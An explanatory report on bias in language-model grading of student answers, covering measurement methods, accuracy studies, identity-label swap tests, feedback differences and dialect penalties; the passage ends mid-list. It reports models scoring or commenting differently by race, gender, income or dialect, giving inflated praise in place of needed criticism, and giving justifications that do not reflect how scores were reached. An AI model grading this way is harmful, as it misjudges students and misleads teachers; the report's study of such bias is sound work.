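# Bias in Language-Model Grading of Short Answers, and Whether Hiding Student Identity Makes Grading Fairer

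## How a language model grades a short answer, and how bias is measured

A short answer question asks students to reply in their own words, in anything from a phrase to a paragraph, and the score depends mainly on content. Teachers like these questions because students can't pick the answer from a list, but someone has to read every reply. Programs that score student writing existed before 2000, but teachers no longer need one built for the purpose. A large language model, the general text generator behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, will score an answer to almost any question if someone pastes it in with the question and some instructions.

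In this report, the *grader* is the language model that proposes a score, and the *marker* is the human who scores the answer. Both use a *rubric*, the written rules for assigning scores. Both should score only the *target skill*, the knowledge or ability that the question is meant to measure. A grader's scores can be close to human marks on average and still be too low for one group of students, so accuracy and bias need to be measured separately.

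### One grading call

*TeachGrade* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists four inputs to a grader: the question, reference information such as a model answer, the rubric with the points available, and the student's complete answer. The grader returns a total score and, if the teacher wants it, a score for each step. Most teachers will also want a sentence or two of justification.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) uses a biology question in which high-school students had to explain how the carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, which binds haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does, makes exercise harder. The rubric lists ten ideas that a full explanation contains. The team wrote a separate prompt for each idea, telling the model to act as an expert in biology assessment and to return a 1 if the idea, such as a change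 in the rate or amount of energy production, was present and a 0 if not. Each prompt included a few answers that a human had already scored as examples. The team ran each prompt three times per answer and kept the majority result, so grading one answer took thirty calls to the model. A teacher using a chatbot will more likely paste everything in once and ask for a mark out of ten.

The model receives one long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates its reply one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on everything earlier in the string. The score is one of the tokens it generates. Evidence about the target skill is not kept separate from the rest of the string, so anything in the string can in principle change the score.

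Some influences on the grade come from the teacher. A model answer reflects the teacher's phrasing and choice of points, which a correct but unexpected answer may not share. If a rubric separates its levels only by adjectives (good, excellent, outstanding), the language model has to supply the standard for each level. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, suspect that such wording is part of the reason ChatGPT did badly at grading the best and worst essays.

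The student's answer also contains much else that could affect the grade, including its spelling, dialect, length, vocabulary and everyday details. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, found that the models gave higher marks to psychology exam essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider range of words. The effects were small, but human marks were almost unrelated to these features. Irrelevant additions could also change a grade, at least in 2023, when Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus tested GPT-3.5 in *Towards LLM-Based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*. Adding either a false equation (3*5=7) or a remark about a cat on a mattress to an answer that ChatGPT had rated "good" left the rating unchanged, but adding both lowered it to "very bad".

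The string can also contain a student's name, for example in a file header. A name is an *identity cue*, meaning anything that tells the grader or marker who the student is or which group they belong to. The string can also contain other students' answers. Kay and colleagues had two ChatGPT models mark the same fifty essays against the same rubric, once in separate chats and once with all the essays in a single chat. In the single chat, GPT-4o's average rose from about 1 point above the human average to 7 above, on a scale of 100, and GPT-5.1 Instant's rose from 3.6 below to 7.3 above. They guess that marks drift upwards as a chat goes on, though they did not test for an order effect. If they are right, a teacher who pastes one class after another into the same chat is treating the classes differently without knowing it.

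A model's written justification is not a reliable record of how it reached the score. When Schneider and colleagues stopped asking the model to explain what was missing from an answer, one rating moved from "very bad" to "good", though the reasoning in the reply stayed mostly the same. The total can also be correct when the scores for individual parts are wrong. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the model gave a mathematics answer 2 points instead of 1 for the differentiation and 0 instead of 1 for the conclusion, so its total still matched the teacher's 4 out of 12.

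### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic difference between groups in the scores they get that the target skill does not explain. A rough way to see what this leaves out is to split a score into parts:

score = target skill + severity + group effect + random error

Random error is the variation in marks when the same grader marks the same work again under the same conditions. The OPRAISE team had each model re-mark 100 essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98%, and GPT-5.4 84%. Random error can hurt individual students, but it averages out across a large group. Its absence doesn't prove that a grader is accurate or fair. As AlGhamdi (2026) points out in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, a consistent grader can reproduce its own mistakes perfectly, and one that marks down the same group every time is also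 consistent.

Severity is a shift in marks that applies to every student. AlGhamdi found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.68 more marks out of 20 than the course instructor on a handwritten computer graphics exam. That difference matters if the pass mark is fixed, but if every student gets the extra 0.68, no group gains on another.

A sum of four terms doesn't fully describe how real graders behave. Kay and colleagues found that ChatGPT pulled marks towards the middle, and their fitted model predicts an overall mark of roughly 66 for an essay that the human gave 50, and roughly 67 for one that the human gave 80. Some of that pull is probably an artefact of having only one academic mark each essay, since an essay that got 80 partly by luck would get a lower mark from anyone else. Pulling marks towards the middle helps whichever group had the lower human marks and hurts whichever had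 the higher ones, even when the grader has no cue about group membership.

Partly correct answers are another source of grading errors. On the smoking question, for answers that contained five of the ten ideas, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the expert on an average of 2.7 ideas, compared with 0.12 for a second human. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on answers that contained all ten. A group that writes more half-right answers will therefore receive more wrong scores. This is bias in the sense above only if the errors mostly raise or mostly lower scores, but Gurin Schleifer and colleagues count mismatches without recording their direction.

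### Three measurements

The cleanest test is to score the same answer twice with one cue changed, for example the name at the top. This is a *swap test*. Averaged over many answers:

swap effect = mean of (score with cue 1 − score with cue 2)

The answer is identical in both runs, so the target skill and the grader's severity cancel out, and any systematic difference is due to the cue. A single pair can't show bias, because random error could have produced the difference. This applies to the one-word example in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), where the cue is the student's race. The uncertainty in the average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If the individual differences have a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread) of half a point, 100 answers give the average to within about plus or minus 0.1 points.

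A swap test that changes only the student's name misses bias from *indirect cues*, which are features of the answer itself that correlate with group membership, such as dialect or a detail of home life. A tester can also rewrite the answer to change the dialect, but must then check that the content has not changed.

To catch what is in the answers, one has to compare groups of real students, and real groups may differ in the target skill. The usual fix is to take human marks for the same answers as the baseline. The *group gap against human marks* is the difference between groups in how far the grader departs from those marks:

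group gap = (grader mean for A − human mean for A) − (grader mean for B − human mean for B)

In an invented example on a ten-point scale, human marks average 7.0 for group A and 6.6 for group B, while the grader's marks average 6.8 and 6.0. The grader is harsher than the human marker by 0.2 points for A and 0.6 for B, so the group gap is −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4 points against B, or 0.2 SD if scores have an SD of 2 points. If a swap test on the same grader shows that changing the name never changes a score, the swap effect is zero but the gap is still 0.4. The gap then comes from something in the answers or in how the grader handles them, and removing the names will not close it.

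The group gap does not show what causes it. It also treats human marks as the true scores, which they are not. Marks pulled toward the middle of the scale can also produce a gap by themselves. If a grader halves every answer's distance from the middle mark, the 0.4-point difference between the groups' human averages shrinks to 0.2, and the formula gives −0.2, a gap in B's favour. A real penalty of 0.2 points against group B would cancel that gap, and the formula would give zero.

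The remaining measurement compares *blind grading*, which means scoring with the student's name and other identity cues removed, with scoring where the name is visible:

name effect = (named mean for A − named mean for B) − (blind mean for A − blind mean for B)

For a language model, this comparison is close to a swap test in which one of the cues is blank. It matters more for human markers, who can't score the same answer twice with a fresh mind. Continuing the example, suppose the marker saw names when giving the two groups 7.0 and 6.6, and a second marker working blind gives them 6.9 and 6.7. The difference between the groups falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the name effect is 0.2. But the second marker is a different person with different standards, which could account for some of that change. Studies that compare years before and after a switch to blind grading have the same problem, since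 the students and the exam change too. The comparison also can't detect a penalty that works through the writing itself. A marker who dislikes a dialect will penalize it with or without a name attached, so the penalty appears in both differences and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### How closely graders match markers

Most studies of accuracy report *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), a measure of agreement between two sets of scores that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more. For a scale with k levels:

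QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got level i from the marker and level j from the grader, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were independent. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one level. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

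The QWK formula doesn't account for groups. The invented grader from before could match the marker exactly, except for taking 0.2 points from everyone in group A and 0.6 from everyone in group B. If the groups were equal in size and the scores had an SD of 2 points, its QWK would be about 0.98, which would usually be considered excellent, even though group B lost 0.4 points more than group A.

Published QWK values range from 0.45 to 0.99 in a review of 49 studies by Emirtekin, which AlGhamdi cites. Hardy's meta-analysis is narrower, covering 890 results from eight studies that all used the same ten school questions. It compares decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, which generate text from left to right, with encoder models, such as BERT, which take in the whole answer at once. Researchers usually fine-tune encoder models, meaning that they train them further on human-scored answers.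 Hardy finds that decoder-only models perform worse than encoder models by 0.37.

Hardy converted the 0.37 back from a coefficient on a transformed scale, so it is not a simple difference between two QWKs. Starting from a QWK of 0.77, it amounts to a fall to about 0.56. Hardy also advises readers to trust only the direction of the estimates. The models are old too, with many BERT models alongside GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and none newer than GPT-4.1 mini. Every encoder was fine-tuned, while 360 of the 890 results come from one study that only prompted its models. Hardy tries to adjust statistically for training method, but without any encoders that were only prompted, it is hard to say how much of the deficit comes from the models' design and how much from the lack of fine-tuning.

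Some of it seems to persist in newer models. On the two biology questions from Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, a fine-tuned encoder disagreed with the expert on an average of 0.8 to 0.9 of the ten ideas. GPT-5.2 disagreed on 1.4 to 1.7, no better than the older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly matched the encoder on one question but disagreed with the expert on 3.9 ideas on the other, which was almost identical. These results cover only two questions, and the team wrote its prompts for GPT-4o, which may have held the newer models back.

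Other 2026 tests report much better results. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.886 between the best model, a version of Gemini, and human marks, compared with 0.948 between humans. Every model it tested did better with a structured rubric. Yan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 3,829 exam answers across several subjects. A direct prompt reached an average QWK of about 0.75, and a method that learns a teacher's grading habits from twenty graded answers per task raised it to 0.85. On the dataset that Hardy pooled, the same method added only about 0.02. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the newest models with a published test, came close to human marks on handwritten mathematics, with very little average bias in either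 direction. Current models probably agree with human graders almost as closely as humans agree with each other when answers are checkable and the rubric is explicit, and fall further behind on explanations that earn partial credit.

Essays remain harder for language models to grade than short answers. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the OPRAISE project used over 750 essays. Its three models combined reached a QWK of 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a result from one institution doesn't reliably predict the result at another.

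The claim that AI marks generously also comes from essay marking. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported the August study by Kay and colleagues, in which seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting method gave a higher mean than the human 66.1, although one of those seven was too close to the human mean to show a clear difference. AI marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. However, the study used first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, and neither of its models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, is a late-2026 model.

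Language models are not always generous graders. AlGhamdi describes a comparison by Wang and colleagues on 4,315 essays, in which the models were harsher than the humans, and a test by Morjaria and colleagues on short medical answers, in which ChatGPT's leniency disappeared once it had a rubric written for the question. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) used models including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Their baseline prompt sometimes led to harsh deductions and missed valid partial reasoning, so they added a second, more liberal grading policy to the prompt.

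## When the grader is told who the student is

Teachers rarely set out to tell a grader about a student's race or family income. These details usually come in with other material, such as a file header with the student's name or marks copied from a class list along with everyone's names. A teacher who pastes in an emailed answer may also paste the signature and an apology for sending it late after a night shift. Some teachers deliberately add labels such as "has a support plan for dyslexia" or "English is her second language", hoping for a fairer result. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, note that training in prompt writing encourages teachers to supply this kind of background.

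School software can give the grader details about a student that the teacher never typed. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) describes databases that link test scores, attendance and disciplinary records with gender, race and family income. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* (Sparks, 2026) quotes Phalen as saying that researchers don't know what student information AI tools can access once a school has connected them to its systems.

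The string also includes earlier messages in the same chat, the notes that some chatbots keep about a user between chats, and any standing instructions in the user's personalisation settings. If a teacher once mentioned that her Year 9 group is mostly new arrivals, that sentence could appear before every answer she grades for the rest of the year. Swap tests so far have mostly put the cue in the prompt or the answer, and nobody seems to have published one that puts it in stored memory.

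Chat history can change grades even when it contains no deliberate cue, as it did with the essays that ChatGPT marked in a single chat. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software course, first in separate sessions and then with all the earlier reports and grades kept in the history. The history clearly changed the grades (p < 0.001) and also changed how the students ranked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between separate and continuous grading was only 0.37 to 0.51, compared with at least 0.67 between repeated runs in separate sessions. Zhou and colleagues advise a fresh session for each batch. A fresh session for each student would be safer because it would also keep one student's details out of the session used to grade the next.

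### Swap tests on scores

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the student. Mentioning race raised scores compared with giving no description, but the scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. Income and type of school did affect scores. In *BAIS*, Mishra (2023) summarises the result as a substantial gap between low-income or public-school students and affluent students at elite private schools. In a later blog post, *Racist or just biased?*, Warr, Mishra and Oster add that the model gave higher scores to a student described as Black and lower scores to one who "attended an inner-city school".

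The 2024 article treats the school and income results as hidden racial bias, because Americans often associate inner-city schools with Black neighbourhoods. That is plausible, but these labels also describe social class directly, and the experiment can't separate the two. Warr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model not to mark down students whose race is explicit, though they say they can't prove it. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), which tested how a model chose between two students for a maths award, offers some support. In early trials that stated the students' race, GPT-3.5 chose neither student more often, and more often wrote that race was irrelevant.

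Warr, Oster and Isaac also found that the bias was more likely to appear when the description changed within a single chat. A teacher who grades a class in one chat, adding a note about each student, creates those conditions.

Few teachers would type "this student is low-income", so the group went on to test subtler cues. For *GenAI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a paragraph in the voice of a seventh-grader describing getting ready to study. The two versions were identical, including the spelling mistakes, except that the student walks around to rap music in one and classical music in the other. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. After readers objected that classical music might stand for something other than race, the group repeated the test with country music instead.

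| Model | Classical minus rap | Country minus rap | Rap score in the first and second tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.20 | −0.30 | 82.52, 83.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +1.74 | +0.55 | 77.22, 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | +1.20 | −1.16 | 83.50, 85.06 |
| Claude Opus (early 2024) | +0.12 | +0.32 | 80.84, 80.47 |
| Gemini (May 2024) | +0.41 | −1.66 | 81.02, 81.42 |

All five models scored the classical music version higher than the rap version, but only GPT-4 Turbo's difference was statistically significant. With five models and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance that at least one difference will be significant by luck. The agreement among the models is slightly stronger evidence, since all five would favor the same version only about one time in sixteen if the cue had no effect. But GPT-4o's average for the rap version rose by 1.56 points between the two tests, more than the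 1.20-point gap between rap and classical.

When country music replaced classical in the comparison, rap no longer scored consistently lower. If the models had been penalising rap as a sign that the student is Black, country music, which people tend to associate with White listeners, should also have scored higher than rap. It seems more likely that classical music was getting a small bonus. The bonus could come from its association with wealth, which would still be bias, or from the many web pages claiming that it helps people concentrate. The graded paragraph was about how to prepare for studying, so a grader might count the choice of music as content. Warr and colleagues concede that the result is complicated but still hold that the models reflect racial bias in society.

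Both versions of the test are limited in how far they generalise. Grading one paragraph 50 times averages out the grader's random error, but the results might differ for another paragraph. The prompt also asked for "highly personalized feedback", which may lead a model to use personal details that would be irrelevant if it were asked only for a score.

Hardy reports a much larger change. ChatGPT, in its ordinary chat window, scored a third-grader's error-filled writing twice, using prompts that differed only in whether they called the student "White" or "Black". The "White" student got 1 out of 2 and the "Black" student got 0. The comments listed much the same misspellings both times, but ChatGPT described them as "several" errors in one case and "numerous" in the other. It credited only the "White" student with "some attempt to convey the story".

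This is alarming to read, but it is one output per label. Suppose the writing is borderline, so that ChatGPT gives it a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, whatever the label. Then:

chance of 1 for "White" and 0 for "Black" = p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this probability is 0.25, so a grader with no racial bias would produce Hardy's result in one try out of four, and the reverse result equally often. Even at p = 0.9 it would produce Hardy's result about one time in eleven. Hardy also found that adding one or two blank spaces at the start or end of a prompt produced very different documents, so changing a word can alter the output for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning.

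To estimate a rate, someone would have to run both versions many times. If the "White" version got a 1 in 30 of 50 runs and the "Black" version in 20 of 50, the difference would be 20 percentage points, give or take about 19. That would be just enough to suggest an effect, and only for that piece of writing. Hardy printed the pair because a teacher may generate only one response, and that is the one the student gets. That's a fair point, but it applies to random error as much as to bias.

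### Demographic details and a rubric, separately and together

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a larger study that used real students' own details. The students were 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 who had answered three open questions about personal growth and social experiences as part of a mental-health trial. The researchers joined each student's answers into one text, which ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 each scored out of 100 in four conditions: alone, with demographic details, with a five-criterion rubric, and with both. The researchers simulated family income and religion because the trial had not recorded them.

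Demographic details raised scores by an average of 2.2 points, and the rubric lowered them by 3.0. With both in the prompt, scores were about 0.5 points above the text-only condition, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). Simply adding the two effects would put scores 0.8 points below the text-only condition, although the paper describes them as offsetting each other. If the 0.5 is the total difference from the text-only condition, as the paper's wording implies, then adding demographic details to a prompt that already had the rubric raised scores by about 3.5 points. So the rubric made the graders stricter but doesn't seem to have made them less sensitive to who the student was. The models also disagreed most when given both, with a correlation between their scores of 0.38, compared with 0.76 for the rubric alone.

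The paper interprets the rise as leniency, with newer models overcorrecting for past bias and inflating marginalised students' scores. The results by group don't fit this very well. White students' scores rose by 1.73 points, Hispanic students' by 1.75 and mixed-race students' by 2.16, while Black and Asian students' scores did not change significantly. By the name-effect formula, Hispanic students gained only 1.75 − 1.73 = 0.02 points relative to White students. Leniency towards marginalised groups would presumably have raised Black students' scores too, and would not have raised White students' scores almost as much as Hispanic students'.

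A narrower version of the leniency explanation could still be right. About 79% of the sample were LGBQ+ and about 32% were transgender or gender-diverse, so most of the White students probably had another label that a model might favour. The prompts gave all the details together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

The results also don't prove that Black students missed out. White and Hispanic students gained almost the same amount, but the evidence for the Hispanic gain was weaker (p = 0.018, against p < 0.001), probably because there were fewer Hispanic students. An even smaller group could gain just as much without the gain being statistically significant. Directly testing the difference between the groups' gains would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

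Another possibility is that any personal information may raise the score of such personal writing. A condition with extra details unrelated to identity would have helped to check this. The paper also doesn't compare the models' scores with human marks, so it can't show whether the scores with demographic details were too high or the scores without them were too low.

Raising every student's score by 2.2 points would only make the grader more lenient, but in a real class the grader gets more details about some students than others. A teacher might add notes for the six students with support plans and none for the other 24, so any effect of the notes would apply only to those six scores.

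### What happens to the comments

Many teachers ask for comments as well as a score, and the effects of labels are easier to see in the comments. Tan and colleagues gave 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models. In the basic prompt, they told each model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". In other versions, they added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

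For each label, the team listed the 20 words that best distinguished the comments written with that label, then measured what share of the words in the comments came from the list. The label for English-language learners raised the share from 4.9% to 8.7%, on a list that included "spelling", "verb" and "mistake". The label "Black" raised it from 1.0% to 2.9%, on a list that included "powerful", "excellent" and "systemic". Some increase was inevitable, because the team picked the words from the same comments it measured. Some of the increase for "Black" also came from mentioning race at all, since the label "White" raised the share of the same words by about a third.

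The differences in the comments are harder to explain away. Students labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. When a student was labeled Hispanic, GPT-4o suggested "family responsibilities" as an example of the other important things students have to do. GPT-3.5 told a student labeled female how community service could benefit "girls like us". Students labeled White got more comments about claims and evidence.

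The essay was identical each time, and the labels did not depend on who had written it, so the models were adjusting to a stereotype of the student rather than to the student's work. One could still defend some of these adjustments as good teaching, since the prompt asked the models to address the student's needs, and a student with a learning disability may well benefit from advice to write shorter sentences.

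Extra praise can harm students when it replaces criticism they need. A student who is told that her story is powerful, but not that her second claim has no evidence, will probably leave out the evidence next time too. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that students can become discouraged when feedback implies that the teacher doesn't trust them to improve. An inflated score can also keep a teacher from noticing that a student needs help. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases. According to the article, human teachers also sometimes soften criticism because they don't want to appear unfair or discouraging.

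Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels, and the effects were often noisy. When the prompt gave a name such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily instead of a label, some of the same language appeared; for example, Black-sounding names led to more of the words on the "Black" list. This is mildly reassuring for a teacher who leaves names in the file headers but doesn't type in labels.

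Du and colleagues tested gender on somewhat newer models, using 600 student essays and three versions of the student's background: John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school, with matching pronouns. They converted each set of comments into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar numbers, and measured how far apart the versions were. The difference between John and Emily was about 0.2 SD for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no detectable difference. The GPT-5 mini result needs some caution because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much that model's comments vary when the prompt stays the same.

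Changing the men mentioned in an essay to women shifted the comments of all six models by a small to medium amount, while changing women to men had no clear effect. The two tests used different sets of 300 essays, so the difference could partly reflect what those essays were about.

The distance between two sets of comments doesn't show which student got the better ones. When Du and colleagues read the comments, they found more language that supported the student's autonomy ("you could explore") when the cues suggested a male student, and more controlling language ("you must") when they suggested a female student. In the word lists from Tan and colleagues, however, "consider" and "may" were more common for female students and "try" for male students. Gender changed the comments in both studies, but the studies differ on who got the gentler suggestions.

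### Penalties, inflation and no effect

The effect can differ even between versions of the same product. In the award test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose a winner between two students with equal totals on a 20-question maths test. Only the first names suggested race, such as Mary or Susan for one student and Latoya or Lakisha for the other. Each model received 2,000 prompts, with the names, order and answer patterns swapped so that neither group had an advantage. GPT-3.5 chose the student with the Black-sounding name in 1,061 of the 1,596 cases where it made a choice (66.5%). GPT-4 did so in 291 of 567 (51.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

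GPT-4 declined to choose about 72% of the time, which was the sensible response to a tie. A grader can't decline, because it has to score every answer. The test also used multiple-choice results, so it is better evidence of how the models react to names than of how they score writing.

In these experiments, GPT-3.5 favoured students with Black-sounding names, scored students described as "Black" and "White" about the same, and marked down students from an inner-city school. These results can all be true because the tasks and cues differed, but they don't show that language models in general penalise Black students or inflate their scores.

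A test of tutoring published in September 2026 found that newer and more capable models were not consistently fairer, although the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests they would be. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini, tutor a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry, and varied what the tutor knew about the student's gender, immigration background, first language and family income. The smallest model treated the groups most consistently, and the four more capable ones all had wide gaps, with no clear order among them. Cues about language and immigration produced larger gaps than cues about gender or income. Because the study tested tutoring, it is only indirect evidence about grading. Another language model judged the quality of the tutoring, though it mostly agreed with human annotators on a sample of 180 turns.

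No study seems to have tested yet whether swapping identity cues changes the scores given by a model released in 2026. Sparks notes the same gap in the feedback study by Tan and colleagues, which did not include ChatGPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have come out since. Current models may well show smaller effects than GPT-3.5 did, but that is a guess. A teacher who doesn't know which way a label shifts the score can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a point or two.

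Leaving the label out is easier, and a teacher can still include some information about the student. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it context about specific students. Instead, she gives it her rubric and a goal for the assignment, such as getting a student who usually writes one to three sentences to write four or five.

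## Penalties for dialect, informal style and second-language English

Even with every name and label removed, the wording of an answer can give a grader indirect cues about the student. A student who writes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" has made a correct point about algebra, but a grader can still take marks off for the wording.

### How wording can lower a content score

The simplest explanation is that models may learn from their training text to associate informality with poor quality. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, suggest that models learn mainly from formal text such as books, news and academic papers, and that the informal writing in their training text comes mostly from social media and casual reviews. The association could also have a more benign source, because students who write well often know more. A grader that treats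 polished writing as evidence of knowledge will therefore be roughly right on average, but wrong about students who know more than their writing suggests.

Most of the direct evidence for such associations comes from tests of stereotypes, not of grading. In the 1960s, linguists played people recordings of the same message in different accents and asked them to rate the speaker. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models that are now out of date. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most of those models attached worse adjectives to the dialect than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave more favourable adjectives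 when the prompt stated the writer's race.

Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports a similar test, which Abdullah and Orji of Dalhousie University ran on ten models that anyone can download. They wrote 260 sentences in each of standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, then measured the probability each model gave to various adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English made "shady" and "unstable" more likely, and Nigerian Pidgin did the same for "corrupt" and "foreign". Nigerian Standard English led to fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. The prestige of a dialect therefore probably matters too, because a simple bias against Nigerians would have affected both Nigerian varieties.

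The effects were small, at 0.18 SD for African American English and 0.12 SD for Nigerian Pidgin. They were also only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effect of swapping "the person who likes red" for "the person who likes blue". This weakens Orji's claim to Dalhousie News that any difference must come from the dialect because the four versions mean the same thing. For Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Better evidence is that all ten models attached more negative adjectives to African American English when judging a roommate, and nine did so when judging a neighbour. Still, a model that attaches more negative adjectives to a dialect won't necessarily give lower marks to answers written in it.

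In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence and articulateness, which bear on grading. The models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent and less articulate than standard English versions with the same intent. The gap generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side, and it also grew when the prompt named the dialect. A teacher who pastes many answers into one prompt is closer to the side-by-side test than one who has each answer graded separately.

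Unusual spellings may cause a model trouble even without a stereotype about the writer. Yang (2026) notes in *The Dialect Tax* that "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" splits into three. Hardy makes a similar point about young children's phonetic spellings, which a teacher can usually decipher but which rarely appear in a model's training data.

Splitting can't be the whole cause, though. Yang found that tweets in African American English needed only about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions, and that Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard American English. When Yang made nine models read everything one character at a time, the accuracy gap on reasoning problems narrowed for four and widened for five. At least part of the gap must therefore come from what the models learned in training. The gap persists in fairly recent models, including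 GPT-5.5.

Finally, the grader may misread a correct point. In African American English, "She busy" means she is busy now, while "She be busy" means she is busy all the time (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, 2025). A grader that treats "be" as a typo misses the difference. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues found that rewording multiple-choice questions in non-standard dialects cut models' accuracy by up to 20%. Three features accounted for most of the loss: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". The study tested answering, not grading, but a model that misreads a question in dialect will probably misread some answers too.

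The remedy for a style penalty depends on its cause. Telling a grader to ignore style might counteract an association between slang and poor work, but it won't correct the grader's misreading of a student's point.

### Informal essays lost marks, but mathematics answers barely did

Jadhav and colleagues wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8"). They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B grade all 240 versions from 1 to 10, and instructed both models not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

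Both models penalised the essays anyway:

| Rewritten essays | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language varied little between essays, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay must have lost roughly two points.

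In mathematics and programming, the average change was about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Only one of these twelve comparisons was statistically significant, with Qwen grading mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. One significant result in twelve could easily be due to chance.

The mathematics answers were all correct, and the models gave most of them close to full marks however they were worded. The near-zero result therefore shows that a grader can recognise a correct solution in slang, but not how it would mark a half-right explanation, where graders make more mistakes and have more discretion.

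The essay result has problems too. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, and they describe no independent check that the informal essays still made every argument as clearly as the originals. They gave one human score to each question, not to each version, so nobody knows whether a human marker would also have marked the informal essays down. The models were not very good graders, as their scores had a correlation of only 0.32 (Llama) and 0.34 (Qwen) with the human scores. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

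With these two models, the instructions to ignore style didn't remove the penalty. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a failure of prompt-based debiasing, but they never ran the test without the instructions, so the penalty might have been even larger without them.

### Real mathematics answers in African American English

Siedahmed and colleagues used answers that real students had typed into ASSISTments, an American online platform for school mathematics. They chose 394 answers from schools with many African American students. Each contained one of four grammatical features of the dialect:

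- multiple negatives, as in "We didn't get no cards" (97 answers)
- verb forms that don't change with the subject, as in "you is adding" (106)
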